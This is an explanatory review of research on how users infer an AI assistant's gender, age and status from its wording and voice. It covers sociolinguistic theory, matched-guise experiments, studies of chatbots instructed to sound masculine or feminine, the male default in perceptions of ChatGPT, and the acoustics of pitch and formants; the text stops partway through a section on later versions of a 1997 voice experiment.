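# How users infer an assistant's gender, age and status from its style

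## How listeners infer who is speaking from how they speak

People form impressions of others from how they speak or write. They do this with strangers on the telephone, people who send unsigned messages, and machines. Linguists and social psychologists have run experiments on this since about 1960, mostly with human speakers. An AI assistant, meaning a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language, has no body, birthday or upbringing, so people who guess at its gender, age or social standing go by its wording and, if it has one, its voice.

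Suppose a user asks how often to water a cactus in winter. Here are three answers, all invented for illustration:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Hedged and warm | "Great question! I think once a month is probably enough. You might want to go easy, since too much water can rot the roots." |
| Terse and direct | "Once a month. More will rot the roots." |
| Formal | "During the winter months, a cactus requires water once per month. Excessive watering causes root rot." |

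The three answers give the same advice for the same reason, but they differ in their cues, which are features of wording or voice from which a listener infers something about the speaker. The first answer opens with a compliment, uses "I" and "you", and contains several hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim ("I think", "probably", "might"). The second is very direct. It states the claim without softening or preamble, and its first sentence lacks a verb. The third uses longer words and complete sentences, and avoids "I" and "you".

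A user might feel that the first answer sounds like a friendly young woman and the third like an elderly official. Those would be attributions: judgements that a speaker has, or sounds as if it has, a certain gender, age or status. (Status here means the standing a listener gives a speaker, such as expert or subordinate.)

A listener who hears formal wording may attribute it to the speaker or to the situation. Formality is a matter of register, a way of speaking suited to a situation. Chaves and Gerosa (2021), in *Why should we care about register?*, contrast register with style in the linguist's narrow sense, which covers the aesthetic preferences of particular speakers or periods. Register depends on things like the topic, the purpose of the conversation and the relationship between the people in it. The situation easily explains a bank chatbot's formality. It explains less when a general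 assistant answers questions about cactuses and divorce in the same window, so listeners have more reason to attribute the formality to the speaker.

### How a form acquires a social meaning

In her 1992 paper "Indexing Gender", the linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs rejected the theory that listeners simply learn which forms women use and which men use. She argued that very few features of language point to gender directly and exclusively. In English, titles like "Mr" and "Miss" do, but hardly anything else does. Ochs proposed that listeners connect other features to gender indirectly, so a hedge would first suggest something else, which they in turn associate with women.

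Listeners first associate a form with a stance, which is the attitude a speaker takes towards a claim or towards the listener. "I think" expresses caution, or deference to someone who may know better. Listeners then associate the stance with a group, because people in a given society expect some groups to be more cautious or deferential than others. With enough repetition, they stop noticing the stance and associate the form directly with the group, so "I think" simply sounds feminine. The linguist Mary Bucholtz describes this process in a chapter of Jaffe's collection *Stance* (2009). She points out that it reverses the usual explanation that speakers hedge because of their gender, since the hedging creates the impression of gender.

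Her example is the word "dude", which the linguist Scott Kiesling studied among American fraternity members. They used it to soften a demand in a board game, to introduce an exclamation, or to play down a friend's enthusiasm. These uses share a stance Kiesling calls "cool solidarity", which is friendly without being intimate. That stance is particularly useful to young men, whose peers expect them to be close to other men but not too close. So listeners came to associate the word with young men, although women say it too.

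One form can start several such chains. In 2008 the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert called the range of related meanings a form can have its "indexical field". Which of them a listener hears depends on the context and the listener. A crisply released "t" at the end of an English word can sound educated, careful, prissy or annoyed. The terse cactus answer could also seem to come from an expert, an impatient person or a teenager texting. Listeners in the same setting can interpret a form differently. At the Californian high school where Bucholtz did her fieldwork, the staff warned her that the Mexican Spanish word "güey" was a vulgar insult. The boys she recorded said it about once every ten seconds, mostly as a friendly form of address.

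Any one linguistic form is so ambiguous that listeners mostly rely on clusters of forms. A hedge combined with a compliment and an exclamation mark fits fewer kinds of speaker than a hedge alone. The social type listeners infer also tends to be more specific than "a woman" or "a man", and closer to "a middle-class mother who talks a lot to children".

Ochs explains that the Japanese sentence-final particle "wa" marks a female speaker because it expresses softness, which Japanese culture links with women. But in *gender, language, and modernity*, the anthropologist Inoue shows that before the late nineteenth century "wa" suggested neither softness nor femininity, and educators thought it vulgar. This history is an objection to Ochs's explanation, or at least to the simple version in which generations of women spoke softly until the particle took on the association. Inoue traces the change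 to the decades when Japan was building a standard national language, a modern press, the novel and public schooling for girls, and when officials and writers took a strong interest in how the modern Japanese woman ought to sound.

I take Inoue's history to be compatible with Ochs's chain as a description of what listeners do now.

A stereotype about how a group speaks need not come from the way the group really spoke. Listeners can learn to link a form of speech with a group from novels and schoolbooks, and they will still use that link to infer who is speaking.

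### Separating style from content

Listeners normally hear style and content together, so if they find one speaker more intelligent than another, the reason could be the accent, the argument or the quality of the voice. The matched-guise test isolates the effect of style by keeping everything else constant while listeners judge the same content delivered in different styles or voices.

Wallace Lambert and colleagues devised the matched-guise technique in Montreal in 1960 to study attitudes to French and English. They recorded bilingual men who could pass as native speakers of both languages, each reading a passage in French and its translation in English. The linguist Schiffman explains that this makes language the only variable. Students heard ten recordings, two from each of four bilinguals (his French and English "guises") and two from filler speakers. The researchers alternated the languages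 and spaced each man's two recordings as far apart as they could. None of the students seemed to notice that they were hearing some men twice. They rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability, and both English-speaking and French-speaking students tended to rate the English guises more favourably.

The same man spoke in both guises, so the differences in rating had to come from what the students associated with each language. The students were also judging facts about a person, such as his intelligence, that could not differ between the recordings.

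The method separates style from content a little less well when the style is hedging, because an experimenter can hold the advice constant and still change what the speaker claims to know. "Once a month is probably enough" gives the same advice as "once a month", but with less certainty, so a listener who finds the first speaker less sure of the facts has understood the sentence correctly.

*Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a chatbot's register affects how users judge its answers. The researchers took answers from real conversations about tourism, rewrote them in a different register while keeping the information much the same, and asked participants which version they preferred. Register predicted which version participants found appropriate and credible better than differences between the participants or between the people who had written the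 answers. This is good evidence that users react to how a chatbot phrases its answers, but the researchers didn't ask whether participants also inferred a gender or an age.

### Real differences and stereotypes about them

When a listener hears a woman in a hedge, is there anything to it? The linguist Robin Lakoff proposed in 1973 that women speak more tentatively than men because they hold a subordinate place in society. Lakoff offered this largely as speculation and called on others to test it. (Some later researchers preferred to call much the same speech "powerless", on the view that it follows status more than gender.)

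In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) pooled 29 studies with 3,502 participants in all. The studies counted hedges, expressions of uncertainty, intensifiers such as "so" and "really", and tag questions, which turn a statement into a request for agreement ("It's hot today, isn't it?"). Women used more of these forms than men, with an average difference of d = 0.23. Here d is the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 is the conventional threshold for a small effect. The difference fell to 0.15 when the researchers removed the most extreme tenth of the samples, and it was also 0.15 for hedges alone.

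If tentativeness follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, a gap of 0.23 means that a listener with nothing else to go on could guess the speaker's gender correctly at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For hedges alone, the figure is about 53%.

The gender gap in tentative speech also varies with the setting. It was 0.28 in research laboratories and 0.09 elsewhere, but all the studies of undergraduates took place in laboratories, so either the students or the setting could explain the difference. The gap was no larger when women talked with men than when they talked with other women, which counts against the idea that women hedge because men outrank them. Leaper and Robnett lean towards the view that tentative speech shows attention to the other person. The gap also depends on the topic. When the communication researcher Palomares had people write e-mails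 on gender-neutral subjects such as a good restaurant, men and women were equally tentative, according to UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*. The difference appeared when people wrote about a topic associated with the other gender.

Hedging is a very weak clue to gender, and a listener who relies on it heavily is relying on a stereotype. Readers who see more text guess much better. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, showed paid online workers 20 tweets by one author and asked them to guess the author's gender or age. Nine workers judged each author. Individual guesses about gender were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote of nine was right for 85.8% of the 2,607 authors.

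Age was harder to guess. A single guess was off by 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.6 years for always guessing the sample's average age. Averaging nine guesses reduced the error to about six years.

Readers mistook men for women more often than the reverse, and they guessed too young, especially for older authors. They mostly relied on real differences between the groups but gave them too much weight. Men in the sample did tweet more about sport and politics, and women did express more joy and tweet more about shopping, but these differences were smaller than readers assumed. Long words and news topics made authors seem older than they were, while slang and frequent use of "I" made them seem younger. Readers also relied on a few cues with almost no basis, such as associating anger with youth, although anger was unrelated to age in these tweets.

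The 75.7% figure can't be assumed to apply to assistants, because much of what readers used was subject matter, such as boyfriends, laundry, football and homework. An assistant's subject matter comes from the user's question, and it has no personal life to mention. Without those topics, its text is closer to the vocabulary that left Flekova and colleagues' readers least confident about gender, which included formal words like "specified" and "negotiable" and cautious ones like "may", "might" and "although". Many assistants write this way. This evidence suggests that readers' attributions will be weaker for an assistant's text than for a person's tweets, and will depend more on the remaining stylistic cues.

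A reader who mistakes a male author for a woman can find out, and a lifetime of such corrections presumably keeps people's stereotypes roughly accurate. Users can't correct their impressions of an assistant's gender or age in this way, because there is no true answer to check them against.

### Hearing a person in a machine

People seem to keep their social habits even when they know they are dealing with a machine. "Computers Are Social Actors", a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber, then at Stanford University, reported five experiments on this effect, which is now known by the paper's title. In one experiment, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they entered them on the same computer than when they gave them elsewhere, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. Other experiments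 used recorded voices. The participants were used to computers, and the researchers concluded that their social responses did not come from a conscious belief that the machine was human.

Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment on desktop computers and reported in 2023 that the effect was gone. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes familiar. It isn't clear what this implies for AI assistants. They converse fluently, which no computer did in 1994, so they offer far more cues. But they are also no longer new, and many people use them every day.

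Politeness and attribution are different responses, and the first could disappear without the second. Sparing a computer's feelings makes sense only if one half-treats it as having some, but people can hear an old man in a voice without treating the computer as having feelings. People who watch a cartoon will readily give the age of a talking teapot, and readers of a novel form a picture of a narrator who never existed. The Montreal students similarly described ten different men, although most of the voices came from speakers they heard twice. Chaves and colleagues cite research on how people perceive minds in which participants applied social stereotypes to artificial agents even while presuming them less intelligent than humans.

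The wording of an experimenter's question therefore matters. A user may sensibly answer no when asked whether an assistant is a woman, then describe it as sounding like a woman in her thirties, so the first question alone would miss that impression. A question can also prompt users to name a gender they hadn't heard. Flekova and colleagues' readers had to choose "male" or "female" for every author, which is reasonable when every author has reported being one or the other. The same forced choice about an assistant would make every participant name a gender, including those who had heard none until they were asked.

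## Gender inferred from an assistant's text

A developer can make a chatbot sound masculine or feminine by adding one line to its instructions. Most assistants have no such line, but some users still perceive them as male or female. Deliberate cues are easier to study because the researcher knows what changed between chats.

### Chatbots instructed to sound masculine or feminine

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults chat with language models and rate how masculine or feminine each chat partner sounded. They recruited the sample to match the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant had five three-minute chats with one of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5), which produced 5,264 usable chats.

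Before each chat, the software put a random number from 0 to 6 into the model's hidden instructions, where 0 meant very masculine language, 3 meant neither masculine nor feminine, and 6 meant very feminine. The instructions contained no examples, so each model had to produce its own version of, say, moderately feminine language. The researchers also told the models to write like a real person in an informal chat, without emojis, and to keep each message to 200 characters.

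Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The researchers told them so at the start, and the chat window labelled the partner "AI agent". At the end 90% believed that it was one, 2% thought it was a human, and the rest couldn't tell. The rules forbade asking the partner about its gender. After each chat, participants picked one of seven descriptions, from "very masculine" to "very feminine", and wrote down their reason. The researchers scored these answers on the same scale from 0 to 6:

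| Instruction to the model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0: very masculine | 1.76 |
| 1: moderately masculine | 1.98 |
| 2: slightly masculine | 2.27 |
| 3: neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 |
| 4: slightly feminine | 3.52 |
| 5: moderately feminine | 3.88 |
| 6: very feminine | 4.27 |

The ratings rose with every step, but they covered a much narrower range than the instructions. On average, a model told to sound very masculine was rated a little more than "slightly masculine", and one told to sound very feminine a little more than "slightly feminine". The largest increase was between "neither" and "slightly feminine".

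Despite this compression towards the midpoint, changing one number in the instructions was enough to change how most people perceived the assistant's gender. Ratings of chats with the same instruction had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the averages for the two extremes lie about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

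We can't tell from the averages why the range shrank. Most participants may have found the "very feminine" chats only mildly feminine, or some may have found them very feminine while others didn't, which would put the average in between. A few participants wrote that they were reluctant to assume a gender or rely on stereotypes, so they may have picked a milder description than they had in mind. Text that a model was told to make "very feminine" also may not seem that way to a reader, particularly in messages of 200 characters. Fadaei and colleagues don't treat the instruction as a correct answer that participants should have guessed.

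### What participants noticed

Participants could recognise a chat's style as gendered and still dislike it. The feminine chats had longer messages, interjections such as "aww" and "oooh", and endearments such as "sweetie" and "darling". Participants called this style warm, cheerful or flowery, though some found it annoying or infantilising. The masculine chats had shorter, more direct messages, which participants found logical and to the point, or blunt and rude.

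These are roughly more extreme versions of the warm and terse cactus answers. But hedging, which dominates the research on human speakers, doesn't appear in Fadaei and colleagues' examples. They picked those examples to illustrate the ratings and didn't count how often each cue came up, so the examples don't show how much of the effect came from the endearments and how much from the length of the messages. A matched-guise test that changed one cue at a time could measure the effect of each.

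Participants also judged their partner's gender by its apparent knowledge and interests. One rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded like a husband or brother. Another saw an interest in football as masculine, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before.

The researchers assigned each chat the topic of sport, relationships or commuting, or no topic. They chose sport and relationships because US time-use figures show men spending more time on sport and women more on socialising. Under masculine instructions, participants found all three models most masculine when the topic was sport and least masculine when it was relationships. Under feminine instructions, the topic made much less difference.

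One possible reason for the asymmetry is that "sweetie" sounds feminine to these readers whatever the subject, while a short, direct message has many explanations besides the writer's gender. The writer could be busy or have little to say about commuting. Readers who are unsure how to interpret a curt message may use its topic to guess the writer's gender.

The same instruction can also create different impressions of gender in different models. With masculine instructions, GPT-5.5 generally sounded less masculine than the other models, and it used fewer exaggerated interjections. With feminine instructions, Mistral Medium 3.5 got the most feminine ratings.

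Some participants pictured a specific social type. One thought a Claude partner sounded like a teenage girl, and another called a Mistral partner a "gym bro". A non-binary participant pictured a soccer mom with no real attitude when talking to a partner whose instructions were to be neither masculine nor feminine.

### The neutral instruction

That neutral instruction produced an average rating of 2.73, 0.27 points to the masculine side of the midpoint. With 737 chats, this lean is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median rating was exactly the midpoint. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that the average participant would find a model neutral if it moved about a third of the way from "neither" to "slightly feminine".

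Removing the intended cues moved the average rating close to the middle, but individual ratings of the neutral chats still varied almost as much as ratings of the others, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Some of that variation presumably arose because no two chats were the same.

Women gave slightly more masculine ratings than men did across the three middle instructions. This is evidence against the idea that people hear their own gender in neutral text, since women would then have given more feminine ratings than men. The evidence is weak because the difference for the neutral instruction barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

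Fadaei and colleagues rightly warn against treating 2.73 as the gender people perceive in an ordinary assistant. The researchers gave their neutral models a scale of masculinity and femininity and instructed them to aim for the middle while imitating a person in a casual chat, neither of which an assistant does when it explains a tax form. The participants also knew beforehand that they would be judging their partner's gender, while a user with a tax form has other things to think about.

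The masculine lean could also have come from cues in the language the models treated as neutral, or from readers who tend to read neutral language as masculine. Labelling the same text as written by an AI or by a person would at least show whether readers' ideas about AI matter. The researchers tried different labels in a small pilot but used only the AI label in the main experiment.

### Gender in everyday use

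Most ordinary assistants don't call anyone "darling", but they do apologise, hedge and phrase things politely. These forms are closer to the ones Lakoff associated with women. Duan, McNeese and Li (2025) ran two experiments on politeness, apologies and tentative language in an AI presented without a gender. *Beyond or within the binary* (Lai and Tang, 2026) cites that work as evidence that people use gendered linguistic cues to interpret even ostensibly neutral systems.

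Lai and Tang interviewed 12 people in China, aged 18 to 27, who used AI assistants every day. The interviewees associated a logical or lecturing tone with men and a patient, supportive one with women. One 18-year-old compared the assistant to an older male student or adviser giving a paternalistic lecture. Another interviewee described DeepSeek as a "science/engineering guy" and Kimi, also a Chinese assistant, as a "liberal arts girl". DeepSeek was good at structured outlines, and Kimi at polishing prose.

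The same person's impression could change with the task. People who went to an assistant for comfort tended to picture a woman, such as a mother, an older sister or an older female psychologist. When they were coding, writing papers or analysing data, they more often thought of it as a tool that was genderless or vaguely masculine. One interviewee perceived no gender and said this was because the tasks were quite formal.

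Some users assigned a gender for reasons that had little to do with the assistant's wording. One woman wanted to understand a man she had a crush on, so she decided to treat ChatGPT as male because she thought men understand men better. She never instructed it to play a man, but she felt that its answers took a male point of view. A lesbian interviewee thought of all AI assistants as female because she found it easier to open up to women. Many users of Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, assumed it was female because of its cartoon of a young woman, before reading any of its text. Another interviewee found that the cartoon's influence wore off with use.

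Assistants also copy their users' style. Interviewees noticed that ChatGPT and other assistants picked up their emojis, expressive punctuation and even queer slang. A user who writes warmly is likely to get warm answers, so two people can use the same assistant and see quite different gender cues. Experiments that show everyone the same text don't measure this effect.

Several interviewees didn't realise they had been giving the assistant a gender until Lai and Tang asked about it. Lai and Tang take this as the discovery of an unconscious habit, but the question could equally have created the impression. One interviewee had never thought of the assistant as having an image, but after the question expected "something like a female figure" on the other side, which fits both readings. The study had 12 interviewees, partly recruited through personal networks, so it can show what kinds of attribution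 people make but not how common each one is.

### ChatGPT with no intended gender

OpenAI gave ChatGPT no human name or face, and at first no voice. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five studies with 1,552 people in ChatGPT's early months. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. Most participants watched a clip, usually about a minute long, of someone else using ChatGPT, one group read only that it was an AI chatbot that could hold conversations, and none chatted with it themselves.

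| What participants saw | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT giving information, writing an e-mail, helping with code or summarising | "Male" or "female" | 75% male |
| The same clips | Eight-point scale, no midpoint | Leaned male (d = 0.42) |
| ChatGPT explaining Hegel's philosophy | "Male", "neutral" or "female" | 93% neutral, 7% male, 0% female |
| The same clip | Seven-point scale | Leaned male (d = 0.17) |
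| A one-sentence description | Gave it a human first name | 69% male names, 17% female |
| ChatGPT summarising a news article | Gave it a human first name | 72% male names, 13% female |
| ChatGPT summarising text | Eight-point scale, no midpoint | Leaned male (d = 0.27) |
| ChatGPT giving emotional support | Eight-point scale, no midpoint | Leaned female (d = 0.29) |

Here d is the number of standard deviations between the average answer and the middle of the scale. The percentages for names include the 15% of people in each study who considered their chosen name neither male nor female. Wong and Kim leave those people out, which raises the share of male names to 81% and 85%.

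The most popular name was Chad, followed by Bob. Chad sounds rather like "ChatGPT", so Wong and Kim repeated the analysis without any name that began with "Ch". The male share fell only from 81% to 78% in the larger study and from 85% to 83% in the smaller one.

The last two rows of the table come from a single experiment with 300 people. Wong and Kim suspected that ChatGPT seemed male because its usual tasks suggest competence, which people stereotypically associate with men. They showed half the participants a clip of ChatGPT comforting a user as a therapist would. Only 31% of those participants put ChatGPT on the male side of the scale.

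The paper describes its eight-point scale as running from 1, "definitely female", to 8, "definitely male", but treats averages below the midpoint as leaning male. If the printed labels were right, every result on that scale would reverse, including the one for emotional support. The description is much more likely to be a mistake, because people who saw the same clips and had only two options chose "male" three times out of four, and the seven-point scale in the Hegel study starts at "definitely male".

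Later studies have also found a male default, the tendency to take a speaker of unstated gender to be male. Fadaei and colleagues report that Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *He or She?*, found it for gender-neutral chatbots, both when they asked people directly (an explicit measure) and when they inferred the association from something else people did (an implicit measure). The default weakened to roughly neutral when the chatbot had a nursing role, according to Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*.

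Steeds, Seaborn and colleagues (2026), in *Is ChatGPT Gender-Neutral?*, found that implicit stereotyping of ChatGPT persisted over time and with experience. Heyselaar's participants, by contrast, had stopped being polite to desktop computers, so stereotypes may last longer than the habit of treating a machine socially.

### How much depends on the response scale

When Wong and Kim offered only "male" and "female", 75% of people chose "male". When they added "neutral", 93% chose that, and only seven of 101 people chose "male". The clips were also different, but that probably doesn't explain the drop.

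Still, the scale can't explain why the answers leaned male. People who have no impression and must choose between two answers should split about evenly, but all seven people who didn't choose "neutral" chose "male". If each had tossed a coin, that would happen only once in 128 times.

Wong and Kim left out the scale's midpoint in some studies because participants with a faint impression of gender could choose it instead of reporting that impression. Without a midpoint, though, participants who perceived no gender have to choose one. Asking them to give the assistant a name seems to avoid both problems, because nobody mentions gender until they have answered. But most English first names belong mainly to one gender, so asking for a human name is itself close to a forced choice.

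Naming may also slightly exaggerate the lean toward masculine. In a 1988 study by Hamilton, people wrote about a generic person, such as a pedestrian, and then described whom they had imagined. They imagined men twice as often as women, but used masculine names two and a half times as often as feminine ones.

The seven-point scales measure the size of the default better, because they let people answer "neither" or register a slight lean. Wong and Kim's participants averaged 0.10 of a point on the male side of the midpoint, and Fadaei and colleagues' participants averaged 0.27 for the neutral instruction. Both results are small, and they are nearly the same when measured in standard deviations (0.17 and 0.21). The agreement may be partly luck, because Wong and Kim's participants watched a clip of ChatGPT in 2023, while Fadaei and colleagues' participants chatted with three newer models in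 2026.

English can push people towards a gender even without an experimenter, because its speakers usually use "he" or "she" when they want a pronoun for a character. According to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Ashley Martin found that people assumed an object was a "he" or a "she" even when it had a name meant to sound neutral, such as Miuu. Many people have also asked ChatGPT about its gender, according to the article, so some users think of the question without a researcher prompting them.

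### Why people guess male

One explanation is that people assume a person is a man unless something suggests a woman. Scholars call male the "unmarked norm" for this reason, and the pattern applies well beyond machines. In experiments that Davis Merritt and colleagues published in 1995 and 2006, people read a story about a character with a gender-neutral name and no gendered pronouns, and about 75% of them labelled the character male.

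Beliefs about whether men or women usually hold a role can't fully explain such guesses. Boyce and colleagues (2019) had people continue short stories about workers such as bakers. A separate group estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but the writers used "she" for the baker only about 30% of the time. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, von der Malsburg and colleagues found an even wider gap. People gave Hillary Clinton a 50–60% chance of winning, yet those who completed a sentence about the next president wrote "she" only about 10% of the time and "they" about half the time.

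People do something similar with objects. Wong and Kim cite a 2022 study by Wardle and colleagues, which found that people who see a face in an object such as a kettle or an electrical socket usually see it as male.

Wong and Kim prefer their own explanation, the stereotype of male competence, partly because a general male bias doesn't predict when people will switch to female. But people rely on a default only when they have no other cue, and a comforting tone is a cue, so the switch is compatible with both explanations.

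Users don't always read a neutral form as male. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) reports that a supposedly gender-elusive Japanese word for "I" made ChatGPT seem somewhat feminine. Most of the research behind the male default is in English.

Another explanation starts from the association of technology with men. Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that AI seems male because people think of it as abstract, rational intelligence. They took about 100,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from abstract ("justice") to concrete ("rock"), and used 12 language models to measure whether each one's typical contexts put it closer to words such as "he" and "man" or to "she" and "woman". The more abstract terms lay closer to the masculine words in all 12 models. When people named the first things that came to mind, they also gave more masculine associations to abstract words. Guilbeault and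 Desikan add that men's faces dominate the pictures in news stories about AI.

The correlation between abstractness and masculinity averaged 0.17, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. That's enough to establish a pattern across a whole language, but we can infer very little from it about any single concept. Guilbeault and Desikan also didn't test how people perceive a chatbot.

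Wong and Kim found that people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female. They had considered the opposite prediction, because digital assistants have a popular feminine image. Siri, Alexa and Cortana launched with female voices in most markets, and people see Alexa as female. If people judged ChatGPT by their general idea of a digital assistant, they should have seen it as female too.

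The share of people who called ChatGPT male in the forced choice was also about the same as the share who called the neutral story characters male. This comparison is rough because the studies are decades apart and used different materials. But if an association between men and technology added much to the ordinary male default, ChatGPT's share would probably be clearly higher.

Wong and Kim raise another possibility, which is that men wrote most of the text that ChatGPT learned from, and that it picked up their style. This might contribute to the lean in real conversations. It can't easily explain the names, because people chose mostly male ones after reading a single sentence about ChatGPT and none of its output. (Some of them may have used it at home.)

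The tasks clearly matter, but they probably shift an existing default rather than create it. Male names made up 69% of all names without the clip and 72% with it. The difference should have been much larger if ChatGPT seemed male because people had just watched it do something competent. People who didn't see the clip may already have known what ChatGPT could do, which would shrink the difference, but there is no sign that the demonstration itself had much effect.

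Emotional support had a larger effect, with a difference of 0.56 standard deviations between the clip of ChatGPT providing it and the clip of ChatGPT summarising text. However, the two clips differed in wording as well as in task. A therapist's answer is likely to contain sympathy and reassurance, and Fadaei and colleagues' participants perceived warmth as feminine even in chats about commuting. To separate the effect of task from that of wording, a researcher would need to test emotional support written in a brisk style and a news summary written in a warm one.

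Han and colleagues found that people saw a nursing chatbot as roughly gender-neutral. Nursing is so strongly associated with women that the chatbot should have seemed clearly female if people judged by the role alone. The result is what one would expect if people assume by default that a chatbot is male and the nursing role offsets that assumption.

Users may differ in how much weight they give such cues. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in a paper for the 2027 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*, examine both the context of the interaction and users' sexist beliefs. Fadaei and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that context influences which gender people attribute to conversational AI. Context may also explain why one person can perceive the same assistant as a lecturing man in the afternoon and an older sister at night.

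## Gender inferred from an assistant's voice

A spoken answer has the same gender cues in its wording as a written one, but the cues in the voice are much stronger. In Mooshammer and Etzrodt's *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (2022), German listeners heard ordinary male and female synthetic voices, and about 90% chose the most extreme answer on a five-point scale from male to female. By comparison, the average rating of Fadaei and colleagues' "very feminine" chats was only a little above "slightly feminine".

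### Pitch, resonance and intonation

Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the throat, vibrate. Listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. This rate is called the voice's fundamental frequency and is measured in hertz, or vibrations per second. Men have longer vocal folds on average, and longer folds vibrate more slowly. According to Mooshammer and Etzrodt, men's voices average about 100–120 hertz and women's about 200–220. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives wider ranges of about 100–150 hertz for men and 170–220 for women. In that study, women's average pitch was 1.8 times men's. Vocal fold length explains most of the gap, and speaking habits may explain some of the rest. Even children know these habits. In a study by Cartei and colleagues (2020), children used higher voices when asked to talk like a nurse or a beautician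 than when asked to talk like a builder or a mechanic.

Pitch alone isn't enough to determine a speaker's gender, partly because everyone's pitch varies as they speak. *The German hearing in noise test with a female talker* gives the pitch ranges of one woman and one man reading short sentences. Hers ranged from 125 to 245 hertz and his from 80 to 143, so a syllable at 130 hertz could have come from either.

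Average pitch overlaps between the groups too. In *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, women reading aloud averaged 189 hertz and men 123, with a standard deviation of 28 or 29 in each group. If pitch follows a bell curve, a listener who knew only a speaker's average pitch could correctly guess whether the speaker was a woman or a man about 88% of the time. In phone interviews, the averages were closer (171 and 133 hertz) and pitch varied more within each group, which lowers the figure to about 69%, still far above the 53% for hedges. Non-binary speakers averaged 157 hertz when reading, almost exactly halfway between the women's and men's averages, but they varied much more.

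Listeners also use resonance. The throat and mouth amplify some frequencies of the sound from the vocal folds more than others. These resonances are called formants, and a longer vocal tract has lower ones. In the simplest model, the vocal tract is a tube of length L, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. It resonates at c/4L, 3c/4L, 5c/4L and so on, where c is the speed of sound. If c is 350 metres per second, a 17.5-centimetre tube, roughly the length of a man's vocal tract, resonates at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. A 15-centimetre tube, closer to a woman's, resonates at about 583, 1,750 and 2,917 hertz. Each resonance is higher by a factor of about 1.17, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.2 that Mooshammer and Etzrodt report for measured formants.

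Men's and women's voices differ much less in formants than in pitch, and speakers also shift their formants whenever they change vowels. As *Rethinking the frequency code* explains, formants are the main thing that distinguishes "ee" from "ah". A listener therefore has to judge whether the formants are high or low for the vowel being spoken.

Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, reviewed 45 recent studies of transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse voices. Pitch was the strongest predictor of the gender listeners heard, but formants mattered more in some cases. Whispers have no pitch because the vocal folds don't vibrate, and one study found that the second formant predicted listeners' judgements of whispered voices. Formants also mattered most in a study of synthetic voices designed to sound ambiguous, presumably because the pitch of such voices is a weak cue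 to gender.

Intonation, the rise and fall of pitch over a sentence, matters less. Voices with more varied pitch tend to sound more feminine, but Rosi and McGettigan describe the effect as relatively small. In one study of transgender speakers, however, intonation correlated moderately to strongly with how masculine or feminine they sounded. The evidence on breathiness is mixed.

Changing a synthetic voice's gender therefore requires adjusting both pitch and formants. Mooshammer and Etzrodt report that Bryant and colleagues (2020) tried to make the robot Pepper's voice ambiguous by varying only its pitch. Of 50 participants, 64% judged the robot male and 30% neither male nor female. Masculine formants may explain the male judgments, although participants could also have judged by the robot's body.

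### The 1997 tutoring experiment

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) asked whether people would apply gender stereotypes to a computer if its voice were the only hint of gender. According to Schneider's *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (2022), a "tutor" computer used a recorded male or female voice to present ten facts about computers and technology and ten about love and relationships. Participants then took a quiz on a second computer. A third, the "evaluator", also had a recorded male or female voice and praised the tutor regardless of how well the participant had done. Participants then rated the tutor and the evaluator.

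The experiment tested three stereotypes, and the ratings fitted all of them:

| Stereotype | How participants responded |
|---|---|
| Praise from a man counts for more | They rated the tutor more competent and sympathetic after a male-voiced evaluator had praised it |
| Women should not take a dominant role | They rated the female-voiced evaluator less friendly |
| Men know about technology and women about relationships | They rated the male-voiced tutor more informative about computers and the female-voiced one more informative about love |

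The researchers didn't mislead anyone about where the voices came from. Afterwards, all the participants said that male-voiced computers were no different from female-voiced ones, and that stereotyping a computer by gender would be ludicrous.

The voices were recordings of real people, so participants who heard a woman were right about the recording. But her gender also affected their ratings of the computer that played her voice, which needs explaining. In an experiment published in 2000, E. Lee and colleagues removed the real speaker by using two synthetic voices that differed only in pitch, at about 115 and 220 hertz. People still responded to them as male and female.

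The 1997 experiment had only 40 participants, about ten for each combination of tutor and evaluator. With groups that small, only large measured differences reach statistical significance, and those often overstate the true differences. So it matters whether other researchers get the same result.

### Later versions of the experiment

Researchers have retested the stereotype about topics the most. In 2002 Morishima and colleagues had synthetic voices describe products on an auction website, including an encyclopedia of guns and an encyclopedia of sewing. Participants found the descriptions more credible when the voice's gender matched the gender associated with the product. This is close to the original result, which involved tutoring.

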